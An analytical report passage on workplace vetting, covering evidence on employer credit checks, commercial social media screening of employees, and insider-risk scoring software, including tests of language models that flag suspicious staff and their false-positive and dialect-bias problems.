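Supporters of credit checks often point to the finances of people caught in wrongdoing. In a 2008 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, investigators described 959 frauds, and in about a third of them the offender was in financial difficulty or living beyond their means. Fremstad points out that only 5.8% of the investigators who received the survey gave usable answers, that each described their largest case, and that they ticked boxes without consulting credit reports. Eric Rosenberg of TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, acknowledged in 2010 that the company had no research linking credit reports to job performance or fraud.

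Even a perfect survey of offenders would lack a comparison group. Tonowski (2010), in *Statement of Dr. Richard Tonowski Chief Psychologist EEOC*, noted that investigators learn about offenders' debts only after catching them, and that nobody had good data on employees with similar needs who "successfully restrained their greed".

Money has motivated many spies, especially in the 1980s. Ronald Pelton, an analyst at the National Security Agency, went bankrupt in 1979, resigned, and within a year was selling secrets from memory to the Soviet Union, which paid him about $35,000. An alert about the bankruptcy would have reached the agency in time for someone to talk to him, although vetting would have ended when he left.

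Money became a less prominent motive for spying after the Cold War. According to the 2008 edition of the Pentagon research centre's espionage count, about 80% of the Americans who had begun spying since 1990 received no payment. Some may still have wanted money, because the FBI caught several before they could be paid, but others acted out of loyalty to another country.

Suppose, generously, that half of all new spies have serious debts just before they start, compared with 10% of clearance holders in general. Someone with serious debts would then be five times as likely as the average clearance holder to begin spying. With about one new case a year per 1.5 million people, the risk for an indebted clearance holder would be one in 300,000 a year. Among the 3.8 million people DCSA was vetting in 2024, a debt rule would flag 380,000, of whom one or two a year would begin spying.

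The calculation is more favourable for ordinary theft, which is far more common, but credit data still has to be compared with other precautions. Richard Tonowski cited evidence that screening applicants does little to prevent dishonesty unless the employer also monitors what employees do. Requiring two people to approve every large payment also protects against thieves with perfect credit, and employers can do this without collecting anyone's financial history.

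### How one threshold treats two groups

Average credit scores differ greatly by race in the United States. Aamodt cites a Federal Reserve report that put the 2003 credit scores of about 300,000 people on a scale with an average of 50. The average was 54.8 for Asian Americans, 54.0 for white Americans, 38.2 for Hispanic Americans and 25.6 for Black Americans. The gaps may have changed since then.

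A single cut-off turns a difference in averages into a larger difference in flags. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves of the same width, but the second group's average is half a standard deviation lower (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). An employer flags everyone below the same score, whatever their group:

| First group flagged | Second group flagged | Ratio of flag rates | Ratio of pass rates |
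|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 1.8 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 13% | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 | 0.98 |

When the employer flags fewer people, the second group's relative disadvantage grows, but only the first row breaches the four-fifths rule.

In 1993, Bank of America's credit checks excluded 11.5% of Black candidates for entry-level jobs and 6.6% of white candidates, according to Fremstad. Black candidates passed at 95% of the white candidates' rate, yet were 1.7 times as likely to be excluded. An administrative judge ruled against the bank in 2010, having found no evidence that recruiters used any criteria when they rejected people over their credit.

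The flags may be less informative about one group than the other, which would make a difference in flag rates harder to defend. At the rates in the middle row of the table, 500 of 10,000 people in the first group would be flagged, compared with 1,260 of 10,000 in the second. If both groups have the same number of future thieves and 25 of them are flagged in each, the flag's precision is 5% in the first group and about 2% in the second. This could happen if the second group's extra debts came mostly from layoffs and low savings.

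Sabrina Volpone and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 applicants with realistic differences in credit scores and combined the scores with other hiring criteria. Using credit produced adverse impact in most cases, even when it was considered only at the last stage, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Aamodt objects that such results may not hold for real employers, who see reports without scores and may receive few applications from people with bad credit. The objection about applications is weaker for continuous vetting, because existing employees did not necessarily expect credit checks when they applied.

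### Medical debt and mistaken records

A credit report shows that a bill went unpaid but not why. Weaver told the University of Illinois News Bureau that a layoff, a family member's illness or the decline of an industry can ruin someone's credit. A Demos survey found that poor credit was associated with unemployment in the household, medical debt and a lack of health insurance. Tonowski said that people with disabilities may be at a disadvantage for similar reasons.

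Employers can leave medical debts out of their rules, as the defendant in the EEOC's lawsuit did. The main credit bureaus stopped listing medical collections under $500 in 2023. A federal rule would have removed the larger ones, but a court struck it down in July 2025.

Some credit records contain errors. Fremstad cites an early Federal Trade Commission study in which more than 40% of people who reviewed their files found something they wanted to dispute, though only about 11% reported errors the study classed as material. People with low scores reported material errors more often. Nobody had yet confirmed these complaints, so they probably overstate the true rate. The pattern still matters for vetting, because employees with errors on file are more likely to fall below a threshold.

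Court records are also a problem because, according to Matsumoto, reports often don't show whether a person was the plaintiff or the defendant. An employee who sued a dishonest builder could therefore look like one who was sued by a creditor. A reviewer can tell the two apart by reading the court file, but an automated rule that counts lawsuits would treat them the same.

### EEOC v. Kaplan

Kaplan, a company that ran colleges, found that some of its financial-aid officers had stolen payments belonging to students. It then began credit checks on applicants for senior posts and for jobs with access to money or student loan data. An outside firm flagged anyone with a bankruptcy, overdue child support, garnished wages, unpaid court judgments above $2,000 or a Social Security number that did not match the credit bureau's. Kaplan reviewed each flagged file and made an ad hoc decision.

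The EEOC sued in 2010, arguing that the checks screened out more Black applicants than white ones. To show this, it needed to know the applicants' race, which the screening firm had not recorded. Eleven states supplied that information from driver's licence records. For about 900 other applicants, the agency obtained licence photographs, and its expert, Kevin Murphy, had five people classify the race of the person in each one. Murphy accepted a classification if four of the five agreed, but fewer than four agreed on 11.7% of the photographs.

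In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Kaplan Higher Education Corporation* (2013), Judge Patricia Gaughan excluded Murphy's evidence and ruled for Kaplan without a trial. The federal appeals court agreed in 2014. Judge Kethledge explained that courts consider whether a method has a known error rate, clear standards, peer review and general acceptance among scientists, and that Murphy's method had none of these. The raters had also seen the applicants' names, which might have biased them. Murphy had compared the ratings with official data for only 57 people and conceded that this was too few to show that the method was reliable.

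The court also objected that the sample was unrepresentative. Of the 1,090 applicants Murphy analysed, 23.8% had failed the credit check, compared with 13.3% of all 4,670 applicants. This was probably the more serious fault, because random mistakes in classifying race tend to make a gap between groups look smaller, whereas an unrepresentative sample can distort the gap in either direction.

Because the case ended there, the courts never decided whether Kaplan's checks predicted theft or whether they disadvantaged Black applicants. Kethledge noted that the EEOC ran credit checks for 84 of its own 97 positions, but the agency's use of the checks is not evidence that they work.

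A similar claim about continuous vetting would not need photographs, because many large employers already record the race of their staff.

### What happened when states banned credit checks

Washington State restricted employers' use of credit reports in 2007, and by early 2016 nine other states had similar laws, according to a paper by Clifford and Shoag for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. New York State's ban took effect in April 2026. The laws typically exempt jobs such as police officer or bank employee. Supporters hoped to help people who cannot get a job because of bad credit and cannot repair their credit without a job.

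Clifford and Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, found that bans on employer credit checks raised employment among residents of the areas with the worst credit, with the largest gains in government and in higher-paying jobs. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they reported that the gains came in neighbourhoods with average credit scores below 620, while there were losses in neighbourhoods with averages between 630 and 650. Employment in finance, which the laws usually exempt, did not change, which makes it more likely that the bans caused the other changes.

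The same researchers examined 74 million online job advertisements to see what employers did instead. After a ban, more of the jobs in areas with low credit scores required a degree or previous experience. These requirements shut out some people whose only strong point was a clean credit report. On balance, the bans led to relatively worse outcomes for Black workers and people under 22.

*Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2025) also found that credit-check bans harmed Black workers. The bans lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points and raised the rate of involuntary separations, such as dismissals, among newly hired Black workers by 4 points. An earlier draft, quoted in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, put the fall in job-finding at 7 to 16 log points, or about 7% to 15% of the previous rate. Because that is a relative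 measure, the two versions may describe a similar effect.

Their explanation depends on how much employers can learn from other sources. They estimate that the errors in tools such as interviews have a standard deviation about 60% larger for Black applicants than for white ones. If the errors are independent, an employer would need about two and a half interviews with a Black applicant to learn as much as from one with a white applicant (1.6² = 2.56).

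A credit check can put a group at a disadvantage on average and still help many of its members. For example, a Black applicant may be well suited to a job and have always paid her bills. An interviewer who cannot judge her reliably will give her good interview less weight, but her credit report helps to reassure the employer. After a ban on credit checks, the employer has only the interview, so it turns down more applicants like her. It also hires more people who turn out to be unsuited to the job, which would explain the rise in separations.

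The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. A ban can help people with very bad credit while hurting Black workers as a whole, because most Black workers do not have very bad credit. Clifford and Shoag's neighbourhood data also do not show which residents got the new jobs.

Both studies concern hiring, when an employer knows little about the person. An employer that has supervised someone for six years already has attendance records, appraisals and colleagues' opinions, so a credit report should add much less to its judgement of their reliability. The case against bans is therefore weaker for existing staff. The work record may not reveal a new motive for theft, such as gambling debts that an accountant has hidden from colleagues. No published study has tested how often a credit alert about such debts comes before a theft.

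## Commercial screening of employees' social media

Private employers can buy reports on their employees' social media posts as well as their debts. Fama, a Los Angeles company with more than 3,600 corporate customers, checks the public posts of job applicants, and in August 2025 it began selling automated rescreening of existing staff (Fama, 2025). A rival, Ferretly, also offers both services. The two companies explain their methods in some detail but have published much less about whether a flagged post predicts how someone will behave at work.

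### Matching accounts to people

An employer gives Fama details such as an employee's name, location and email address. According to Fama's *How Does a Social Media Background Check Work?*, the company then searches more than 10,000 public sources, including LinkedIn, X, Facebook, TikTok, forums and news sites, but not private accounts. Fama keeps a profile only if at least three identifiers match.

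Fama told its customers that when it matched profiles on two identifiers, more than 32% belonged to the wrong person, compared with under 1% when it used three. Two identifiers, such as a name and a city, can fit many people. LinkedIn alone had more than 40 people called Bob Johnson in Scottsdale, Arizona. Fama gave no sample size for the two-identifier test.

Even a small error rate affects many people in a large workforce. If an employer screened 10,000 employees with three profiles each, and 0.5% of the profiles belonged to strangers, about 150 profiles would be wrong. Most of those strangers will have posted nothing that would be flagged, so far fewer than 150 employees would be harmed. The stricter rule also misses some real accounts, and aliases are as much of a problem as they are in government searches.

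Ferretly adds up weighted evidence to match social media accounts to a person. According to Ferretly, a matching phone number or email address has a weight of 75%, a similar profile photo 80%, an unusual name 50%, a common name 30%, and a location within about 60 miles 25%. Strong matches stay in the search, and the client confirms the others.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. More than ten million people live within 60 miles of central Los Angeles, and Ferretly treats a name as unique even if it finds four people with that name on the platform. Other evidence depends on earlier matches, because the software compares photos and usernames with those on profiles it has already linked to the employee. If the first profile belongs to a stranger, the stranger's other accounts will match it very well, so one mistake can add several accounts that seem to confirm each other.

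### What the software flags

Fama has eight categories of adverse content and one positive category, for community work such as volunteering. Ferretly's *Behavioral Attributes* lists a broader set:

| Subject | Fama | Ferretly |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility | Intolerance, trolling | Prejudice, disparaging remarks, rude gestures |
| Violence and crime | Violence, threats, crime | Threats, images of weapons or gore |
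| Drugs | Cannabis, other drugs | Drug or alcohol mentions, drug images |
| Sex | Sexual content | Nudity, suggestive language |
| Self-harm | Part of the threat category | Separate category |
| Swearing | Only if the client adds keywords | Separate category |
| Politics | Generally leaves out mainstream beliefs | Separate category |

Clients of both companies can adjust what the software looks for, so two employers may get very different reports on the same person.

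Several categories include lawful behaviour. Fama's violence flag covers photos of people with firearms, which could include a hunter's holiday photo, and its cannabis flag covers CBD products, which are legal in much of the United States. Fama's *What to Look for in Modern Employee Screening and Rescreening Technology* tells employers never to assess personal opinions, religious beliefs, or lawful off-duty behaviour that has no bearing on safety, performance or company policy. But Fama's guide to background checks lists "cultural alignment", meaning whether a candidate's values match the team's, among the things employers look for. A candidate's values seem hard to judge without considering their opinions.

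Ferretly's politics category covers posts about politicians and about issues such as abortion, immigration and the environment. When the company dropped its separate label for extremism and terrorism, it moved some of that content into the politics category, according to its *Reframing Background Checks with Behavioral Analysis*. To find that content, an employer now has to switch on a category that also covers ordinary political opinions.

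Fama says its analysts check every flagged item for tone, context and relevance. Fama then sends the client a timeline with screenshots and category labels, after removing information about protected characteristics such as race and religion. Newer reports also include charts that compare the employee with others the client has screened. According to Ferretly's *Social Media Report*, clients can review the flagged posts themselves or have a Ferretly analyst do it.

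Fama asks anyone who wants a sample report to contact its sales team. The closest public example is a 300-page report that a TikTok user attributed to Fama, described in Seitz's Daily Dot article *'They're spending a lot of money on this software'*. The report labelled some tweets the person had liked as "bad" because they contained swear words. It is probably a poor guide to the current product, because Fama's standard flags now leave out swearing and X has since hidden users' likes. Employees can ask Fama for any file it holds on them, according to *Fama Technologies*, an entry in the list of companies kept by the CFPB, a US consumer regulator. They can then check the file for posts that belong to someone else.

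### Rescreening after hiring

To rescreen an employee, the employer ticks a box and chooses an interval in months. Each new report covers only what has appeared since the last one. Fama looks for new profiles each time and automatically keeps those from earlier screenings, according to its *Product Release Notes*. If the first report mistakenly included a stranger's account, posts from that account could therefore appear in later reports until someone notices the mistake.

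Fama advertises its rescreening service as "Ongoing Insight, No Monitoring" and says it is not about "prying into private lives". The distinction between rescreening and monitoring is reasonable when an employer checks someone once before a promotion, but much weaker when the checks are monthly, because they cover the same public posts as a constant feed, up to a month later. Ferretly's *Best Social Media Screening for 2025* describes a similar service, with weekly, monthly or quarterly checks, and calls it monitoring.

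### The companies' own figures

According to Fama (2026), 6.45% of its screenings in 2025 revealed "misconduct risks", 34% more than a year earlier. The rate was 33.6% in media and entertainment and 16.7% in technology. Harassment and trolling made up 37.2% of the flagged behaviour, intolerance 23.9% and sexually explicit content 17.8%.

These figures count people whose posts met Fama's definitions, not misconduct at work, and they can change when the method does. Fama reported flagging more than 10% of the candidates it screened in 2022, 3.3% in 2023 and 4.8% in 2024. The last two figures come from Fama's *New Report* (2025) and exclude likes on X. People's behaviour is unlikely to have improved threefold in a year, so most of the fall probably reflects a change in counting. The later rise may be partly real, but new customers, new sources or better software could also explain it.

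The choice of categories also makes a large difference. For *What's on job seekers' social media sites?*, Zhang, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2020) read the Facebook pages of 266 American job seekers and found profanity on 51.1%, content suggesting violence on 10.2%, and discriminatory content on 1.9%. An employer that added swear words to its keywords could therefore flag about half of its staff.

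Fama's figures can also be used to estimate roughly how many alerts rescreening would produce. Its initial reports cover seven years, or 84 months. If 6.45% of 10,000 employees had one flagged post each in that time, monthly rescreening would flag about eight people a month. But *Mitigating Modern People Risk With Social Media Screening Benchmarking Data*, also from Fama, gives an average of 18 flags per adverse report in financial services. If each person's 18 flags fell in different months, rescreening would produce about 140 alerts a month. Most of these would concern the same few hundred people, whom the employer would already know about.

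Fama's partner DISA says audits show the reports are over 99.95% accurate, without explaining what "accurate" means. It might mean that a post belongs to the right person and fits its label, but that would not show that the person is a risk to the employer. If the figure is per post, someone with 2,000 posts would have one misclassified post on average. No independent accuracy test of either company's product appears to be public.

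### What a flag could predict

An employer might screen posts to protect its reputation, to predict misconduct or to judge personality, and each purpose needs different evidence.

Screening to protect an employer's reputation relies least on predicting conduct at work, because a post can itself embarrass the employer however well the employee behaves there. Fama's *Social Media Screening for Employment Because Behavior Matters* makes this case, warning of consequences for organisations when employees "celebrate violence" online. Software that recognises what people find offensive is reasonably suited to this task, but predicting whether anyone will notice a particular post is much harder. Most posts attract little attention, and asking an employee to delete one is a milder response than dismissal.

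Using flagged posts to predict misconduct requires evidence that people with such posts behave worse at work. Fama instead offers striking cases, including a candidate who had posted a hit list and a manifesto, and a physician who was illegally selling human body parts. In such cases the post is itself evidence of a plan or a crime, which is reason enough to investigate without a statistical study. Explicit threats should get an urgent human review. But these cases don't show that trolling or crude jokes, which are far more common, predict misconduct.

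In the closest test in the research, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, Becton and colleagues (2017) examined the Facebook pages of 146 undergraduates and found profanity on 49% and alcohol or drug content on 58%. Neither was related to the workplace misconduct the students admitted to. The students may have hidden their worst behaviour, a sample of 146 could have missed a weak correlation, and the study did not test rarer content such as threats. Still, it gives employers no reason to treat profanity or alcohol and drug content as a warning sign.

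Software can judge personality from posts to some extent. Peters and Matz (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, to rate people's personalities from their Facebook updates. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own questionnaire answers, and were more accurate for women and younger people on several traits. If conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.2 with job performance, an estimate that had a correlation of 0.29 with conscientiousness would have a correlation of only about 0.06 with performance, assuming it contained no other useful information. A newer model might estimate the trait better, but even a perfect estimate would reach only 0.2.

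### Recruiters' ratings and later performance

In *Social Media for Selection?*, Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues (2016) tested whether recruiters could do better with whole profiles. They saved the Facebook pages of 416 students at a large American university who were looking for jobs or soon would be. Eighty-six recruiters each rated about five students without seeing their CVs. A year later, the researchers asked the students about their jobs and obtained supervisors' ratings for 142 students.

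Recruiters' ratings of the students' suitability had a correlation of −0.08 with the students' later performance. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.25 to 0.09, so anything more than a very weak positive relationship is unlikely. Students who seemed more conscientious on Facebook received slightly worse ratings from their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.21. The students' test scores and confidence in their own abilities did predict the supervisors' ratings, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.31, so those ratings were not simply random.

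The recruiters also failed to predict who would leave a job, but only about 12 people had left, so this was a weak test. The ratings tended to favour women and white applicants. The sample included about 29 Black and 45 Hispanic students, too few to measure the racial differences precisely.

Some earlier results were more encouraging. Kluemper and Rosen, in *Future employment selection methods*, found that judges could typically tell high performers from low performers from their profiles alone. A later study by Kluemper and colleagues compared ratings of Facebook profiles with job performance for 56 students. Ratings of emotional stability and agreeableness predicted performance, but ratings of the other three main personality traits did not. The 2016 study deserves more weight because it was larger and used experienced recruiters.

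Zhang and colleagues then looked at what had influenced the recruiters, using 140 students from the same data. Recruiters gave lower ratings to students whose pages showed their religion, alcohol or drug use, or sexual behaviour, according to LSE Business Review (2020). In a separate study of 81 people, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a more structured assessment, such as one that trained the raters, would predict performance better. It did not appear to, but a study this small could have missed a modest improvement.

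All these studies used human raters and looked mainly at general performance. No published study seems to have tested whether AI-made flags on employees' posts predict later misconduct. Fama's customers could test this fairly easily. If 10% of flagged employees and 5% of unflagged employees faced discipline within a year, a sample of about 4,000 employees would probably be enough to detect the difference. As in any trial of a new vetting system, managers should not see the flags until the year is over, except those for explicit threats.

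### Dialect and religion

Text classifiers can treat two people differently even when they mean the same thing. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) examined tweets that human raters had labelled for offensiveness. The raters had marked tweets in African American English as offensive more often, and software trained on their labels reproduced the disparity, labelling these tweets offensive up to twice as often as other tweets.

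This difference grows when software reads years of posts. Suppose it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless posts in standard English and two in 1,000 in African American English. Someone with 500 harmless posts would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag if they wrote in standard English and a 63% chance if they wrote in African American English. A good analyst would clear many of these flags, but only if they understood the dialect.

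Language models can also treat people differently because of their dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, on texts in African American English and in standard English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They also sentenced hypothetical murderers to death in about 28% of cases when the speaker used African American English, compared with 23% for standard English. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but had not removed this hidden prejudice.

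The problem also occurs in German. In a 2025 study, Bui and colleagues gave several newer models texts in seven German dialects and in standard German. All the models associated dialect speakers with negative traits and made decisions that were biased against them. Models have changed a lot even since this study, and neither Fama nor Ferretly seems to have published a test of its own software on dialect, so the size of the problem in their products is unknown.

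Religion raises similar problems. A model might associate a religion with violence. In a 2021 study by Abid and colleagues, 66 of GPT-3's 100 completions of a sentence about two Muslims were violent. The screening categories can also conflict with religious belief. If an employee quotes scripture to argue that homosexuality is a sin, one reviewer may see intolerance and another a protected belief. Filtering the word "Christian" out of the report does not resolve that disagreement.

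### Why hiding a trait does not remove its effect

Fama removes protected traits from the report that the client sees, but only after its software has processed the posts. Suppose a Black employee teases a friend in African American English and the classifier wrongly marks the post as trolling. Fama deletes any mention of her race, but her employer still sees a flag that she might not have received for the same joke in standard English. The employer is also less likely to notice if Black staff are flagged more often, unless it links the reports to its own personnel records.

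Protected traits can also affect a score through other data. Fisher Phillips' *Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates' Social Media* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, warns that the accounts a person follows, their contacts and their location can stand in for such traits. Some flags reveal a trait directly. Both Fama and Ferretly flag posts about self-harm, which may reveal that someone has a mental illness. An employer may want to know this in order to help, but it is difficult to pass on the warning without revealing the illness.

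Removing all information about the writer could make errors worse. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) note in Appendix E that the same words may be acceptable among some users but abusive when others use them. Sap and colleagues found that raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was in African American English. But in the German study, telling the models that someone spoke a dialect made the bias worse. A vendor would have to test whether such context helps its own system.

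Redaction is also less useful for existing staff than for applicants. A manager who has worked with someone for years usually knows their race and may know their religion. Redaction can still hide traits that colleagues may not know about, such as an early pregnancy or sexual orientation.

### Whether a machine is fairer than a manager

Vendors argue that the realistic alternative to their product is managers searching for people online themselves. Fama's *6 Common Misconceptions About Social Media Background Checks* warns that one look at an applicant's Instagram account can reveal their religion or sexual orientation. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, adds in *Screening Candidates' Social Media May Lead to TMI, Discrimination Claims* that an employer who has seen such information will find it hard to prove that it did not affect the decision.

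There is good evidence that this risk is real. Acquisti and Fong (2020) sent applications from fictional candidates to more than 4,000 American employers. The applications did not mention religion or sexual orientation, but an employer who searched for a candidate online would find a profile that did. Nationally, the Muslim candidate received 13% fewer interview invitations than the Christian one. This difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers found clear discrimination in more Republican areas. Gay and straight candidates received invitations at about the same rate.

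A minority of employers seem to have searched, perhaps between a tenth and a third. If a third did, and the 13% difference is accurate, those employers must have invited the Muslim candidate about 39% less often. If only a tenth did, the difference would have been only 10% even if they had all rejected the Muslim candidate, so either more employers searched or chance inflated the difference.

The experiment supports the vendors' claim that managers should not do their own searches. But forbidding those searches without buying a screening product would hide religion just as well and cost less. Vendors therefore also need to show that their reports are useful enough to justify any bias they add. The experiment also involved job applicants, not existing employees. Few managers are likely to look up every long-standing employee each month, so for existing staff the product may add many searches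 that would not otherwise happen.

A fair test would randomly assign similar teams to commercial screening, searches by managers, or no searches. After a year, researchers would compare how often employees in each group were questioned or disciplined, and how much serious misconduct each approach caught or missed. Vendors could also run the paired-file test suggested for DCSA on their own software now, using fictional profiles that differ only in dialect or religion.

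## Insider-risk scores from workplace messages and computer logs

Employers' own systems hold much more information about staff than a vendor can find in public posts. Insider-risk software reads records of logins, downloads, emails and chat messages, and scores how likely each employee is to steal data, leak it or do other harm. Staff log in under their own names, so the software rarely confuses one person with another unless someone has broken into an account. Deciding which unusual behaviour matters is harder.

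### How a score is built

The software first learns what is normal for each employee, such as when they log in and how many files they open. It then measures how far each new day departs from that baseline, often with a formula like this:

departure = (today's value − usual value) / usual spread

An accountant who normally downloads 20 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, might download 60 on the last day of the quarter. That is four standard deviations above her own average. But if other accountants download an average of 55 files that day, with a standard deviation of 15, she is only a third of a standard deviation above her peers. Using both comparisons helps if the peer group is well chosen. Comparing her with the receptionists in her office would make her look even more unusual than comparing her with her own history.

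*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) describes a research system that combines many such departures. A language model reads ten events at a time and rates them from 0 to 1 on 17 risk indicators, including activity outside the person's normal hours, the number of files opened, use of USB drives, and actions that do not fit the person's job. A second model reads the ratings in order and classifies groups of events as malicious or not. Its instructions describe sustained overall ratings above 0.5 as a "confirmed insider threat", even though the ratings are only the first model's estimates.

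Commercial systems also add weight for employment events, such as a resignation, and then rank people or alerts by score. Analysts work down the list as far as their time allows, and someone will always be at the top, even when nobody has done anything wrong.

### Microsoft Purview

Companies can add Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management to their Microsoft office software. According to Microsoft's product documentation, an employer starts from a template such as "data theft by departing users" and can connect its human-resources records. When those records show a resignation, the software starts scoring that person's activity, including downloads from shared folders, copies to USB drives and emails to outside addresses.

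The score rises if the activity exceeds the person's usual daily level, if an earlier case ended in a confirmed violation, or if the employer has put the person in a priority group. The software can also compare how much data someone moves out of the company with how much is moved by colleagues who have similar jobs or use the same shared sites. An analyst reviews each alert and either dismisses it or opens a case.

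Waiting until an employee resigns makes a flag more likely to be correct, because theft is more common among people who are leaving. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 takes confidential files in a given period, but one in 50 of those who have resigned does. If a system catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, about 8% of the people it flags across the whole workforce would be thieves, compared with 65% among the leavers. Waiting would also spare most employees from scrutiny. However, it would not have helped with Ames or Teixeira, who kept their jobs while they passed on secrets.

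Other templates start from a poor performance review, a demotion or a threatening message. If an employee complains about a manager and then receives a bad review from that manager, the review could put the employee under closer watch. Microsoft used to name these templates after "disgruntled users" and now names them after "risky users".

By default, the product replaces usernames with codes when analysts look at alerts. This makes it harder for an analyst to go easy on a friend or be tougher on someone they dislike. It works less well once the analyst opens the evidence, because an email signature, file name or job title can reveal who the person is. As with Fama's redacted reports, hiding the name does not remove any bias from the score. Microsoft does not appear to have published how often the alerts are right.

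### Why researchers mostly use invented employees

In 2010 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, began a programme called Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales. The programme funded a rare test on real data, which Ted Senator and colleagues described in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013). Their system, PRODIGAL, analysed about 5.5 million actions a day by about 5,500 employees of one company. A separate red team added invented cases of malicious insider activity to the records for PRODIGAL to detect.

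In its best result, PRODIGAL ranked a randomly chosen malicious day of one person's activity above a randomly chosen harmless one 97.9% of the time, compared with 90% for the hypothetical lie detector in the National Research Council's example. Even so, 2.1% of harmless days would on average rank above a malicious one, so with 5,500 employees, an analyst working down one day's list would typically go through about 115 harmless people before reaching the offender.

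The researchers also did not know whether any of the 5,500 real employees were stealing data. They knew only which cases the red team had added, so if PRODIGAL had found a real thief, they would have counted it as a false alarm.

DARPA also supported the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University, a computer security centre, in creating synthetic data. The data consist of logs from simulated companies, covering logins, emails, web visits, files and USB drives, with cases of theft and sabotage labelled. One widely used version has 2,000 employees, 99 of them malicious, and nearly 80 million records over 18 months.

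Most research now uses synthetic data of this kind. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* notes that companies rarely release real logs, which contain private messages and trade secrets. Few companies have enough confirmed cases to train or test a model. In a simulation, researchers know who the offenders are, and different teams can test their methods on the same data.

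But the simulated workforce has a much higher share of malicious employees than a real one. In the version above, 5% of employees are malicious, 500 times the base rate of one in 10,000 used in the first worked example. The text is also artificial. For example, one simulated web page visited by a malicious employee reads "spy bait bait distort evade". Spotting such a string is weak evidence that a model can tell a resentful message from a tired one.

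### What recent tests measured

*OrgForge-IT*, released in March 2026, simulates 51 days at a modern company, including chat messages and login records. It has three problem employees. Jordan carelessly leaves a password or similar secret in shared code, Tasha becomes disgruntled and looks at other departments' work tickets, and Jax steals data. Ten language models first chose which employees to escalate, then gave a verdict on each. The main rankings cover only Tasha and Jax, because the first stage requires at least two warning signs and Jordan shows only one. A separate scan checks for mistakes like Jordan's.

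The benchmark scores the verdicts with F1, calculated as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

Eight models identified both offenders but also misidentified one innocent person as an offender. Their precision was therefore two in three and their catch rate 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.80. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B were among the eight, despite the false-positive rates of 2.1% and 81.3% mentioned earlier. Those rates are the share of innocent employees wrongly escalated before any of the offenders had started misbehaving. DeepSeek wrongly escalated one of 48, and Llama 39.

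The two models tied because F1 measured only their final verdicts. On the first stage alone, DeepSeek's F1 was 0.80 and Llama's was 0.09, but Llama's second stage cleared all but one of the innocent people its first stage had escalated. A company that used Llama would have had a model read nearly everyone's files and messages to accuse three people.

These eight models wrongly accused Chris, the victim of a crime. Seventeen minutes after Jax phoned Chris, someone logged in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar computer on a home internet connection. Chris was working normally on his own devices that day. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that an intruder had used the account. Two smaller Claude models cited the same evidence but still called Chris suspicious, which suggests that newer and stronger models may do better. Employers should still expect weaker models to make this mistake,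 because intruders often use stolen accounts.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DMFI*, fine-tuned language models on the CERT data. One model scores the text of emails and web pages, and another scores a summary of what the employee did and when. A small network combines the two results. In an example from the paper, an employee logs in at 1:34 a.m., connects a USB device and visits WikiLeaks. The strangest text scores 0.83, the behaviour scores 0.93, and the combined score is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.5.

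DMFI caught 93% to 94% of malicious sessions (a session is one employee's activity on one day) and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless ones. Its precision was about 95%, but that figure depends on the test data, in which about one session in five was malicious. Good results on CERT data also may not hold on more realistic simulations. *OrgForge-IT* reports that existing methods average an F1 of 0.99 on CERT data and 0.83 on a newer simulation called ChimeraLog.

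The test score for the system with 17 indicators makes it look more accurate than it was. Alghamdi and colleagues tested it only on the logs of CERT's 99 malicious employees, mostly from around the time of their attacks, so 46% of the groups of events in the test were malicious. The best version had an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.63 for flagging every group. Its published precision and catch rate imply that it wrongly flagged about 86% of the harmless groups. These were difficult cases because they came from just before and after an offender's attack, and Alghamdi and colleagues do not claim that the results show how many false alarms an employer would have.

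| Test | Unit counted | Share that was malicious | Caught | Harmless units flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OrgForge-IT*, DeepSeek v3.2 | Employees | 2 of 50 | 2 of 2 | 2.1% |
| *OrgForge-IT*, Llama 3.3 70B | Employees | 2 of 50 | 2 of 2 | 81.3% |
| Kong and colleagues | One employee's day | About 20% | 93–94% | About 1% |
| Alghamdi and colleagues | Ten events | 46% | 94% | About 86% |
| *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Log entries | 4 of 385 | 4 of 4 | 10% |
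| The same test, GPT-4o | Log entries | 4 of 385 | 4 of 4 | 45% |

Error rates are comparable only if they refer to the same unit. Employees in the PRODIGAL test each performed about 1,000 recorded actions a day. If a model wrongly flagged 10% of those actions, an ordinary employee would have about 100 false flags a day. If it instead wrongly flagged 10% of employees each year, there would be far fewer false flags.

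### What the rates would mean for an employer

A company with 10,000 employees who each work 220 days a year would have 2.2 million working days to judge. If DMFI's false-positive rate of 1% held, it would produce about 22,000 false alerts a year, or 100 per working day. If one employee stole data on ten days, DMFI would probably flag nine of them, so its precision would be about 0.04%, compared with 95% in the test.

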